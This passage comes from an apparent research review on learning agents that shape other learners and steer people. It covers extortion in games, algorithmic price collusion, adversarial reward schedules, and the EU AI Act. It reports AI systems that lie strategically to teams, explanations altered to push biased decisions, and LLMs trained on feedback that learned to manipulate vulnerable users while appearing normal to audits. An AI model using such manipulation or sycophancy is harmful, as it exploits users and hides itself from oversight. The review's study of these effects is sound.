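Exact gradients are available only in very small games. For larger ones, Meulemans and colleagues derived COALA-PG, a policy-gradient rule that works from experience alone, without the other agent's parameters or learning rule. As in SHAPER, the agent is a single neural network that keeps its memory across all the games it plays with a partner.

Crediting each of the shaper's actions correctly is difficult. A naive learner usually plays a batch of games in parallel, say 16, before it updates. An action by the shaper directly affects the rest of one game, but it also slightly shifts the learner's next update, which affects all 16 games that follow. COALA-PG therefore credits an action with later returns from the whole batch and divides the current game's return by 16 to keep the two effects in proportion. The policy-gradient version of M-FOS omits this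 scaling, so it gives the current game's return 16 times too much weight, which can outweigh the benefit of shaping.

In the main experiment, each run consisted of 20 games of 10 rounds. Learning-aware agents met a naive learner with probability 75% and another learning-aware agent otherwise, without being told which. After training, they extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other, so they had learned to tell the two apart from their play. When the experimenters trained the same network with the M-FOS rule instead, the whole group defected. The group also defected under COALA-PG without naive learners. These results come from five training runs per method.

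A second test used CleanUp-lite, a small grid world in which two players collect apples. Apples grow faster when someone cleans a polluted river, and each player can attack the other, freezing it for five steps. COALA-PG agents trained against naive learners got them to do most of the cleaning and to attack less often. The naive learners still earned more than they did against agents trained with other shaping methods. This is encouraging, but it isn't the no-shaping test, because it leaves open whether the learners would have earned more with another naive learner.

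### Adapting within a single game

An agent with a memory can also learn without changing its parameters. It can infer from the history of the current game what kind of partner it faces and adjust its play, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* whether in-context learning could replace the naive learners in the training group.

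Their agents played 100-round games, half with another learning agent and half with a fixed strategy that remembered only the last round and had all five of its cooperation probabilities drawn at random. The agents again had to infer whom they were playing. Some trained with A2C, a standard policy-gradient method. Others used PPI, a new method in which a network learns to predict the whole interaction and then favours actions that do well in simulated play. Pairs of learning agents came to cooperate with both methods.

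The proposed explanation is that being open to extortion leads to cooperation. An agent that adapts during a game is open to extortion by any agent that learns across games. When both agents adapt in both ways, each tries to extort the other, and this pushes both towards cooperation. Weis and colleagues tested the links of this chain separately:

1. Agents trained only against random fixed strategies learned to find a good reply within a single game.
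2. The experimenters froze such an agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, earning about 0.9 per round with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C. Mutual cooperation would have paid 1.
3. Two agents that had learned to extort then trained against each other and moved to cooperation. With A2C, some pairs later fell back into defection.

The second step shows that being open to extortion does not by itself protect an agent. In this game, when the exploiter averages 1.25, the frozen agent gets at most 0.5, half of what it would get from mutual cooperation. It may still have done better than under mutual defection, so extraction isn't certain. In the third step, by contrast, both agents can be extorted and both keep learning. The claim is better supported when limited to that case, though the A2C relapses suggest that the resulting cooperation can be fragile.

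When Weis and colleagues either told the agents whom they were playing or removed the random strategies, learning agents ended up defecting against each other. This fits the extortion account, but it also fits another explanation. Agents may learn to cooperate with the random strategies that happen to reciprocate, then carry the habit over to partners they can't identify. Labels would break that habit, and removing the random strategies would prevent it from forming. Better evidence comes from early in training, when agents in the mixed group began games by trying to extort each other and cooperation rose afterwards. A more decisive experiment would keep the random strategies and the hidden identities but limit how far one agent can adapt within a game. If mutual extortion drives the cooperation, that agent should be harder to extort, and cooperation should weaken.

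### Profits that buyers pay for

So far, cooperation between the players has harmed nobody else, but in markets it often does. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers who repeatedly set prices between 0 and 1. Demand is fixed, and the cheaper seller gets all of it. If their prices are equal, they split it. A monopolist would charge 1. When the two sellers compete and can choose among 100 prices, the equilibrium price is at most 0.02, because each wants to undercut the other.

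One seller, the learner, sets its prices with a no-regret rule, and the other, the optimizer, knows this. Suppose the optimizer draws its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 in every round. If the learner charges $p$, it sells with probability $1-p$ and earns $p(1-p)$ on average, so its best price is 0.5, which earns it 0.25. The optimizer sells in the half of rounds when its own price is below 0.5, and it earns 0.125 on average. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price, and the crude strategy helps the learner more than the optimizer.

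The optimizer can do better with a different fixed distribution. Let it charge more than $p$ with probability $c/p$, for every $p$ between some number $c$ and 1. The learner then earns $p\times c/p=c$ whatever it charges in that range, and a slight adjustment by the optimizer makes a price just below 1 its best choice. The optimizer undercuts that price whenever it charges less than 1, and earns

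$$\int_c^1 p\cdot\frac{c}{p^2}\,dp = c\,\ln\frac1c,$$

which is highest at $c=1/e$. Each seller then earns about 0.37 per round, and buyers pay about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best distributions numerically for up to 200 possible prices and found average prices close to this figure. Their general theorem guarantees much less. If the optimizer averages $g$ per round, it must often have charged at least $g/2$, so a learner that always charged $g/2$ would have made many sales. Having no regret, the learner must earn at least about $g^2/8$, which is only 0.017 when $g$ is 0.37.

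The optimizer's strategy doesn't react to the learner, so it contains no threat to punish low prices. Economists have usually treated such threats as essential to collusion, and have attributed high prices without them to sellers who fail to maximize profit. Neither explanation applies here. If the learner has no swap regret and the optimizer repeats its best distribution, neither seller can gain more than a vanishing amount per round by switching algorithms.

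The learner passes both the no-shaping test and the security test comfortably. When both sellers use mean-based no-regret rules, or both have no swap regret, their prices fall to the competitive level and they earn almost nothing. The optimizer's strategy raises the learner's payoff to 0.37. But the strategy fails the third-party test, because buyers pay exactly what the two sellers earn together. A learning rule that resists manipulation does not help the buyers, because this optimizer only commits to a distribution of prices and does not manipulate the learner.

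In the model, high prices only transfer money from buyers to sellers, because buyers never leave, however high the price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues extend the result to markets where the higher-priced seller keeps some customers, but total demand is still fixed. If buyers could refuse to buy, sellers would have less to gain from high prices, and lost sales would add to the harm.

### What decides the outcome

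The game determines whether the players can gain jointly and where that gain comes from. In a zero-sum game, the shaper can gain only at the other player's expense. Under the original settings of the climate-investment simulation that Duque and colleagues used, even investors who cared almost exclusively about companies' environmental records hardly changed total wealth or spending on mitigation. Under the altered settings, Advantage Alignment increased the combined wealth of companies and investors, but not necessarily the wealth of each.

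Being evenly matched helps the players in the prisoner's dilemma but hurts the sellers in the pricing game. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that learned to exploit its opponent extorted one that could only adapt. When both agents could learn to exploit as well as adapt, they pushed each other towards cooperation. In the pricing game, two similar learners drive prices down, which benefits buyers. When a learner faces an optimizer, both sellers gain at the buyers' expense.

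The partners an agent trains with affect how it treats new ones. Agents trained with COALA-PG learned to extort when they trained only with naive learners, and to defect when they trained only with each other. When they trained with both, they cooperated with each other but still extorted the naive learners. Training on a varied population therefore improves relations between capable agents without protecting less capable ones.

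In all of these prisoner's dilemma experiments, the shapers maximized their own return. Against an adapting opponent, that objective favours a high $\chi$, because X's payoff rises from 3 towards 4.33 as $\chi$ grows. A shaper that maximized the sum of both payoffs would choose $\chi=1$, where the sum is 6. In the pricing game, though, the same change of objective would hurt buyers, because two sellers who maximized their joint earnings would both charge 1, and buyers would pay that instead of 0.74. An objective that includes the other player's payoff prevents extraction from that player, but it protects buyers only if it includes them too.

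## How an algorithm can learn to steer people

An optimizer can plan how to steer a person only if it can predict how that person's choices will change with experience. Researchers can't observe people's learning rules directly, so they fit candidate rules to recorded choices and test how well those rules predict new choices.

### How well simple rules predict people

Much of this work began with advertising auctions, where economists want to infer what a click is worth to each bidder. The traditional method assumes that bidders are at a Nash equilibrium. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) assumed only that they have low regret, and applied this assumption to data from Microsoft's search-advertising auctions. The analyst can calculate how much regret a bidder's actual bids would imply at each possible click value, then choose the value that implies the least. *An Experimental Evaluation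 of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) tested this method on people bidding in simulated auctions and found it at least as accurate as the equilibrium method.

Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, allowed more for human error. They averaged all candidate values $x$, weighting each by $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$, where $R(x)$ is the regret that $x$ implies and $\lambda$ sets how strongly regret counts. In one laboratory game, people chose between two actions for 200 rounds. The equilibrium method estimated a hidden payoff of 10 as 13.7, the least-regret method as 13, and the weighted average as 10.2. Over 108 sessions of 12 such games, the typical (root-mean-square) errors were 3.41, 3.25 and 2.29, respectively.

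With the true payoff filled in, the row players in the same game averaged 8.99 per round, while always choosing Down would have earned them 9.32. Their regret was about 3.5% because they still played Up in 11% of rounds. This was low enough for an observer to estimate their payoffs, which is most of what an optimizer needs to compute a good commitment.

Predicting a learner's next move also requires knowing its learning rule. In *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) fitted several rules to two weeks of bids by thousands of advertisers on Microsoft's Bing. They tested the rules under stable conditions and then under a shift, fitting them to night-time bids and predicting the higher daytime bids of 260 bidders. The table shows average errors, which are comparable only within a column because the forecasts differed in length.

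| Model of the bidder | Error, stable conditions | Error, after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps towards higher profit (online gradient descent) | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Best bid against the whole past | 23.8% | 16.8% |
| Best bid against the last hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |
| Machine-learning model (random forest) that sees only the last two bids | 10.4% | 20.3% |

Under stable conditions, assuming low regret adds little to the predictions, since a model that ignores profit predicts slightly better. The shift is a more informative test, and the gradual low-regret rule did best there. Of the four rules, the one that picks the bid that would have done best over the whole past is closest to the mean-based learners in the steering theorems, and it predicted poorly under stable conditions. These bidders seem to move gradually from their current bid rather than jump to the one with the best total,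 so a plan that relies on running totals might mistime its switches against them. Some advertisers may also use bidding software, in which case the data are only partly about people.

The model can also be wrong about a bidder's goal. When Noti and Syrgkanis allowed for bidders who want a certain level of visibility as well as profit, the error under stable conditions fell from 12.0% to 10.8%.

Psychologists have found similar limits in their standard models, which summarize past rewards in a few numbers and adjust them a little after each outcome. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) combined such models with neural networks and questioned whether a few running values are enough. In *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues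 (2025) used an algorithm to search for better equations and argued that the usual linear updates may oversimplify how people respond to rewards.

An imperfect model can make steering nearly useless. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) simulated a learner that makes 100 choices between two options. A designer who wants the learner to favour one option chooses in advance which 25 rounds each option pays a reward in. The learner used *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimated value for each option and moves it part of the way towards each new reward. A schedule optimized for this learner made it choose the target option 64% of the time, compared with 55% for a schedule designed by intuition. A schedule optimized for a different model of choice reached only 53%, which is worse than the intuitive schedule.

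### Training an adversary on recorded choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, avoided having to choose a rule. Their method has four steps:

1. They collect choices from people doing a task under ordinary conditions.
2. They fit a recurrent neural network to these choices. After each trial, the network takes in the person's last action, the reward and whatever is now on the screen, updates its internal state and outputs a probability for each possible next action.
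3. They freeze this network and use it as a stand-in for a person. A second network, the adversary, trains against it by reinforcement learning. The adversary chooses rewards or stimuli and scores whenever the stand-in does what the adversary wants.
4. They run the adversary on new people. The stand-in no longer chooses anything, but it follows each person's actions, and its internal state tells the adversary what that person has learned so far.

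The stand-in is necessary because the adversary needs hundreds of thousands of training steps, far more than anyone could run with live participants. The stand-in can also be tiny, and the supplement to Dezfouli et al. lists networks of only 3 to 10 cells for the three tasks.

| Task | People behind the stand-in | New people tested | Limits on the adversary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose left or right, 100 trials | 484 | 157 | Exactly 25 rewards on each side | 70% chose the target side, against 50% by chance |
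| Press a key for common shapes but not for rare ones, 350 trials | 770 | 139 | Exactly 10% rare shapes; no information about the person | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with random order |
| Invest with a partner, 10 rounds | 232 | 209 with a selfish adversary, 155 with a fair one | Can only choose what share to repay | Selfish adversary earned more; fair one narrowed the gap in earnings |

In the choice task, the adversary rewarded the target side until the person settled on it. It then placed the other side's rewards in rounds when the person was unlikely to choose that side. Some people tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try at the other side, so the adversary put a reward on the other side just after they had left it. If someone moved away from the target, the adversary briefly rewarded target choices more often.

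As in the three-action game, the optimizer builds up a preference and then exploits it before it fades. The 70% measures how far people's choices shifted, not how many rewards they lost as a result. Anyone who always chose the same side would have collected 25 rewards, whichever side it was.

The effect on errors in the key-pressing task was smaller, about two extra mistakes in 350 trials. The adversary couldn't observe the person and could only change the order of the shapes. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people are more likely to press by mistake, but kept them spread out enough that people didn't become alert. Dezfouli and colleagues left out participants with 32 or more errors, so the result applies to people who were doing the task reasonably well.

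The investment task comes closest to extraction. In each round, the person receives 20 units and decides how many to send to the adversary. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the adversary repays any share of it. If it repays less than a third, the person ends the round with less than 20. When trained to maximize its own earnings, the adversary repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. The fair version, which had a different objective but the same ability to predict people, also began by building trust, but then used repayments to even out the totals.

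Dezfouli and colleagues also tested each adversary on a type of learner it wasn't trained against. The adversary trained against Q-learners made them choose the target 73.4% of the time, but only 58.1% when it faced the stand-in for people. The adversary trained on human data reached 76.4% against that stand-in and 55.2% against Q-learners. Knowing that the other party learns from rewards is therefore of little use without knowing how it learns. The stand-in was also an imperfect copy of real people, who chose the target less often than it did. This may be because the two groups of participants differed, or because the adversary creates conditions that never occurred in the data used to build the stand-in.

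In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) describe a later competition that used the same choice task. Academic teams tried to bias people's choices using either quantitative models or general psychological principles, and the organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people. Dan and colleagues report that the most successful approach was based on a quantitative model. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes an entry that did not rely on predicting each choice. It offered people a regular pattern of rewards while they stayed on the target side and interrupted the pattern when they left it.

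All these experiments were short and the stakes were tiny. Participants in Dezfouli and colleagues' study received 40 cents, plus a cent for each reward or unit earned in the choice and investment tasks. People may think harder when more money is at stake, and they have more chances to notice a pattern if they face the same adversary every day. The results show that a small model of ordinary behaviour is enough to shift strangers' choices within minutes, but not whether the influence fades with repetition.

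### Advisers, explanations and a robot teacher

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) gave the adversary a more realistic role. Twenty-five teams of three students answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, the players divided points among themselves and the assistant according to how much they trusted each one, and the team scored the points given to those who were right. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was honest and 75% accurate. For the last 15, it tried to lower the team's score. It would soon have lost all influence if it had given only wrong answers, so it used a model of the team's trust to decide when to lie. When it lied, it gave the same answer as the player who had been most accurate so far, if that player was wrong.

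The attack significantly lowered scores in the 13 teams where it used a neural network to model trust (p < 0.01). Scores also fell in the other 12 teams, where it used a model from psychological theory, but that drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The teams came to distrust the assistant, but only after it had done damage.

Musaffar and colleagues compared each team with its own honest rounds, which doesn't show how much of that damage was due to planning. An assistant that gave more wrong answers at random would also lower the score. The gap between the two attackers (p < 0.05) is better evidence that a good model of trust matters, although the two may also have lied at different rates. A control assistant that told the same number of lies at random moments would show how much damage the planning added.

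In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) altered the explanations for an AI model's recommendations but left the recommendations unchanged. People judged whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a text was biased or toxic. They saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation showing how much each feature had counted towards it. Li and Yin trained a model of how people use this information, with data from only 42 to 80 people per task. They then searched for explanations that would push people towards a chosen answer while still supporting the AI's actual recommendation.

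When the goal was discrimination, the altered explanations made decisions significantly less fair by one of two measures in three of the four tasks. When the goal was accuracy, they significantly improved decisions in three of the four. In both cases, people rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as ordinary ones, but each person saw only one kind and so could not compare them.

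This method influences people but doesn't steer them in the strict sense, because it picks the best explanation for each decision separately and doesn't use what the person learned from earlier ones. It therefore needs to model how people respond, but not how they adapt.

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, modeled how people adapt and used the model to teach them. People guided a robot arm with hand gestures and had to learn to correct for its drift to one side. The researchers first recorded 12 people learning this unaided and fitted a model of how their understanding changed. The robot then planned its movements to bring a new person's understanding in line with how the arm actually moved, while intervening as little as possible. It began by exaggerating the drift, which briefly worsened people's performance but made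 the drift easier to learn.

Ten participants each tried one version of the arm with teaching and another without, in varying order. Their commands were significantly closer to optimal with teaching (p = 0.001). The robot therefore passed a version of the no-shaping test, though the group was small and each attempt lasted about a minute. The participants didn't report learning faster or understanding the arm better. People can thus fail to notice helpful influence as well as harmful influence, so their own reports are a poor way to tell the two apart.

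### Systems trained on users' reactions

Recommender systems and some chat models share the basic setup of these experiments. A company records how users react, trains a system to predict or get good reactions, and lets it choose what people see next. But a system can get more clicks by giving people what they already want. To show that a system steers people, researchers would have to find that it changes people's later choices and that the system performs better because of this change.

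Some of the best measurements of recommenders concern how they select content. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed users with those they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking favoured emotional posts that were hostile to political opponents, and users didn't prefer the political posts it picked. It therefore put people's clicks ahead of their stated wishes, but the comparison doesn't show that it changed their clicking habits.

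OpenAI withdrew an update to its chat model GPT-4o in April 2025, days after release, because the model had become too flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. This is the developer's own diagnosis, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings because several things changed at once.

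Flattery can also change what people intend to do. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 1,604 people. After discussing a personal conflict with a flattering model, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers higher and were more willing to use the model again. Training on ratings would therefore reward the answers that shifted people's judgement. But the researchers chose the flattery, so the experiments don't show a system learning to flatter.

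*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows that language models trained to earn positive feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate those who were open to it. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else. An audit based on average conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

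There is evidence that training on feedback can produce manipulative behaviour in simulation, and that flattering answers affect real people. It is still an inference that any deployed system plans a sequence of answers around how a particular person learns. A company could test this by training one version of a system on immediate ratings and another on ratings over many sessions, then randomly assigning users to each. If the second version gets higher ratings by first changing what users want, the two groups should also differ in later choices made without either version.

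### What Article 5 forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans two forms of manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or others. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that distort behaviour in a similarly harmful way by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

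Steering by reward schedule could fall under the first prohibition, but most of the experiments would not. The choice task used a hidden schedule to change what people chose, but it cost them a few cents at most. The same technique in a trading or gambling app that drained people's savings would much more plausibly count as causing significant harm. Explanations that push a judge towards harsher decisions for one group could also qualify, because the harm may fall on someone other than the person being steered. The robot teacher would not qualify, since it caused no such harm.

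The word "purposefully" is harder to apply to a system that learned the technique by itself, because a developer who trains on clicks may never have intended any manipulation. The article covers distortion that is either the system's objective or its effect, and under the Act's recitals nobody needs to have intended the harm. This suggests that a learned schedule could be covered, but a defendant could still argue that a technique nobody chose was not purposeful. The recitals also state that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

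The second prohibition covers only listed vulnerabilities. Learning in a predictable way is not one of them, although a schedule aimed at children or at people in debt could qualify. Both prohibitions also concern the behaviour of persons. If the steered learner is a software agent that buys or negotiates for someone, the owner may lose money without making a distorted decision, so it is much less clear that Article 5 applies.

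## How people respond to extortion and to repeated influence

Press and Dyson's extortion strategies rely on the other player adjusting towards whatever earns more. In experiments, many people matched with extortioners refused to cooperate, even though cooperating would have earned them more.

### Sixty rounds against an extortioner

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 biology students each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The payoffs were those of the earlier extortion example at 10 cents per point, so each player earned 30 cents for mutual cooperation and 10 cents for mutual defection. The instructions didn't specify whether the opponent was a person or a program.

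The strong extortioner ensured that its gain over the mutual-defection payoff was three times the student's, and the mild one ensured that its gain was 1.5 times the student's. The generous programs reversed the inequality, so that if the two players earned less than mutual cooperation would have paid, the program's shortfall was 3 or 1.5 times the student's. Against all four programs, the student could earn the most by cooperating in every round. The last column of the table shows what a student who did so would have earned in a long game, calculated from each program's cooperation probabilities.

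| Program | Program earned (cents per round) | Student earned | Student's earnings from always cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 19.2 | 12.8 | 19.1 |
| Mild extortion | 20.8 | 16.5 | 25.4 |
| Mild generosity | 23.5 | 26.0 | 30 |
| Strong generosity | 23.7 | 28.0 | 30 |

The extortionate programs outscored the students they played, but the generous programs earned about 18% more than the extortionate ones. The strong extortioner earned about half of the 37.3 cents per round it would have earned against a fully cooperative student. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the extortioners, compared with 67.7% with the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing a generous program.

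Money doesn't explain the gap, since switching from constant defection to constant cooperation would have raised a student's pay by about 9 cents per round against the strong extortioner and about 8 cents against the strongly generous program. Hilbe and colleagues interpret students' refusals to cooperate as costly punishment. When a student cooperated 10% less with the strong extortioner, the student lost 1.1 cents per round and the program lost 2.9.

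Simple habit could produce much the same result. Over the whole experiment, students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the other side had cooperated and 22.0% otherwise. A player who followed only these two probabilities, without learning anything or wanting to punish anyone, would cooperate in about 37% of rounds with the extortioners and 63% with the generous programs. Those rates are close to the observed ones, but habit doesn't explain why cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. More than half of the participants said that equality had affected their decisions, so fairness probably played a part too.

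*Extortion* (Milinski, 2021), a later review of these experiments, describes the students as giving in during the first half of the game and punishing afterwards. The cooperation rates don't fit that description well. Most of the students never gave in, and cooperation with the extortioners rose slightly, from 30.3% at the start to 39.7% at the end.

### Longer games against a known machine

Sixty rounds may be too few for people to work out a strategy that partly depends on chance, and people may resent unfairness less when it comes from a machine. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested both possibilities with 256 students. They used the strong versions of the extortionate and generous programs, varied the length of the game, and told only half of the students that they were playing a computer program. Each player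 got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Not told it was a computer** | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more, by a wider margin |
| **Told it was a computer** | No clear difference | Extortion earned more (2.94 against 2.26 points per round) |

Extortion came out ahead only when the game was long and people knew what they were playing against. Under those conditions, cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. The extortioner averaged 3.13 points in the last 60 rounds, more than mutual cooperation pays. But under the relation that the program enforces, the students playing against it averaged only about 1.65 points over the whole game, compared with about 2.75 for those who played the generous program.

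When people didn't know that the extortioner was a program, their cooperation with it fell over 500 rounds, so more experience did not help it. They moved away from steady cooperation, which would have earned them the most. Wang and colleagues suggest that reciprocity can keep people from discovering this. Someone who answers each defection with a defection rarely finds out what steady cooperation would earn. Students who knew they were playing a computer were more willing to cooperate after it had defected, which gave them a chance to learn that cooperating earned more.

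The students were told that their opponent was a fixed computer program, so they knew both that no person was treating them unfairly and that punishment could not bring better terms. Either fact could explain why they gave in. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would respond the same way to a human who plays a fixed strategy. Another useful comparison would be a program that people know can learn. If people resisted that program as much as they resist an unidentified opponent, the hope of changing the opponent's behaviour would matter more than resentment of a person.

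### When refusing to cooperate stops working

Unlike a fixed program, a human extortioner can respond to punishment. In two later experiments, people could choose whether to extort each other, and the stronger party had a reason to ignore the other's refusals.

In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) had one person play separate prisoner's dilemmas with two partners for 60 rounds. In the main version, every ten rounds this central player could replace one partner with a third person, who earned nothing while waiting. Central players counted as extortioners if they cooperated at least 10% less than their partners but still made cooperation profitable for them. Thirteen of 29 central players met this definition when they could replace partners, compared with 1 of 17 when they could not.

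The threat of replacement made refusal much more expensive. In 51.3% of cases, central players replaced partners who had cooperated half of the time or less, compared with 17.4% for more cooperative partners. Extortioners soon replaced most of the few partners who openly resisted them. An extortioner's least cooperative partner earned €4.59 over the whole game, compared with €7.53 for the least cooperative partner of a central player who did not extort.

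Extortioners earned 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners 16.1, while in the other groups with replacement both sides earned 22.1. This comparison exaggerates the effect of choosing to extort, because the definition of extortion selects central players who cooperated less than their partners, and defecting on a cooperator pays well. It is safer to compare the games with and without replacement. The power to replace partners raised central players' earnings from 20.7 to 24.3 cents per interaction and had no significant effect on their partners' earnings per interaction, though partners now had to take turns sitting out.

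In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) studied pairs in which neither player had power over the other. In 18 pairs, one designated player could win a €10 bonus by finishing at least 10% ahead after 49 rounds. In another 18, either player could win it, and 15 pairs played without a bonus. The bonus was large compared with the €14.70 each player would have earned if both had cooperated throughout. Players cooperated in 35% of moves when a bonus was on offer, compared with 55% without one, and the share of rounds in which both defected was nearly twice as high.

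Ten of the 18 designated players finished far enough ahead to win the bonus. Their partners often responded to exploitation by defecting, but the players whom Becks and Milinski classed as extortioners didn't become more cooperative as the game went on. Not counting the bonus, these extortioners earned less than the players classed as generous in pairs with no bonus, but the €10 more than made up the difference.

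Partners in this experiment could still have denied the designated player the bonus by defecting in every round, because a player who always defects can't fall behind. They defected in about 62% of rounds, which reduced the designated players' earnings but often left them in the lead. Complete refusal would have worked here because the bonus depended on finishing ahead, but not against a central player who could bring in someone else.

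Milinski's review suggests that about 40% of people may be potential extortioners, based on experiments that made extortion safer or more rewarding than usual. The share seems to depend heavily on the situation, since only one of the 17 central players without replacement power was an extortioner. The weaker parties in these games also couldn't leave. Wang and colleagues argue that people facing a determined extortioner can avoid extortion only if they can exit the game. The partners of Becks and Milinski's extortioners might have left if they could. When only one player could win the bonus, these partners were asked whether they would play with the same person again, and they answered 5.1 on average, on a scale where 7 meant "not at all".

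### Robots that lose their influence

People can also escape influence by learning what the other party will do. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, studied this with a simulated self-driving car that tried to slow down human drivers. The drivers earned points for making progress and avoiding collisions. The car planned as if it had committed to its move first and the driver would always choose the best response, such as braking when the car merged in front of them.

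Each participant met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout. The 45 online participants chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. By the end they passed significantly more often than at first, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded even at the start. Ten others drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and in all three settings they got significantly further in their last encounter than in their first. They had practised without the other car until they reached expert-level scores, so the improvement probably came mostly from learning how the other car behaved.

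In a second experiment, 11 people walked across a room while a drone tried to cross in front of them. Each person did this 25 times with each of two drones. One drone planned in the same way as the car and always backed off when the person came within a certain distance. The other planned to keep people uncertain about whether it would avoid a collision, and in practice it switched at random between backing off early and late. The less predictable drone spent significantly less time in reverse, so people gave way to it more.

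The evidence that the predictable drone's influence faded is weaker. That drone spent more time in reverse during the last eight crossings than during the first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The comparison between the drones also treated repeated measurements of the same 11 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Because the less predictable drone sometimes waited longer before backing off, it may have seemed bolder as well as harder to predict. A third drone that always backed off late would help separate these explanations.

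The predictable drone's weakness was that it hadn't really committed to going first. Once people learned that it would always give way at a certain distance, they could safely walk ahead. In the simple games discussed earlier, an optimizer could repeat its Stackelberg strategy without losing influence, because its opponent's best response stayed the same. But people learn to challenge a robot that plans as if it had committed and then gives way when challenged.

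Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, replaced the fixed model of the person with one that changes:

$$a_H^t=\pi_H(s^t,z^t),\qquad z^{t+1}=g_s(s^t,a_R^t,a_H^t,z^t,\phi^t),\qquad \phi^{t+1}=g_l(s^t,a_R^t,a_H^t,\phi^t).$$

Here $s$ is the physical situation, and $a_R$ and $a_H$ are the actions of the robot and the person. The variable $z$ is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively, and $\phi$ describes how that strategy changes in response to the robot. For example, a driver may at first become more cautious when a car cuts in, but start speeding up to block it after many such encounters. The robot can't observe $z$ or $\phi$ directly, so it estimates both from the person's behaviour and plans for how its actions will affect later encounters.

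Twenty people drove alongside a car using this method, a car using the older fixed model, and a car that added random noise to the fixed model's actions. They met each version 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. All three influenced drivers at first, but only the car with the changing model kept its influence. Drivers made less progress alongside it than the others, found it harder to predict and felt they had to change their behaviour more.

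The noisy car's failure shows that a little randomness isn't enough to maintain influence. The successful car could change its plan as the driver's habits changed, and people seem to have found that harder to anticipate than noise around a familiar plan. Drivers might still learn to cope with it over months of commuting, which would involve far more than thirty encounters. But the experiment shows that a person's ability to adapt protects them less when the other party is modelling how they adapt.

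### Where people's defences fail

A planner that assumes a person follows a fixed rule for maximizing money can go wrong in two ways. The person may change the rule, as the drivers did, or may care about something other than money. The second problem is easier for the planner to correct. If people value fairness, the planner can include that in their payoffs and offer terms just good enough for them to accept. People then get a larger share of the gains, but the planner can still exploit them.

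People can't object to unfairness or change their habits in response to a pattern they haven't noticed. Reciprocity requires less awareness, but people still need to see a hostile act before they can return it. Hilbe and colleagues point out that no single move reveals an extortioner, yet the students' habit of answering defection with defection still limited what the programs could take. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary hid its influence in the timing of rewards, so participants saw nothing hostile to return.

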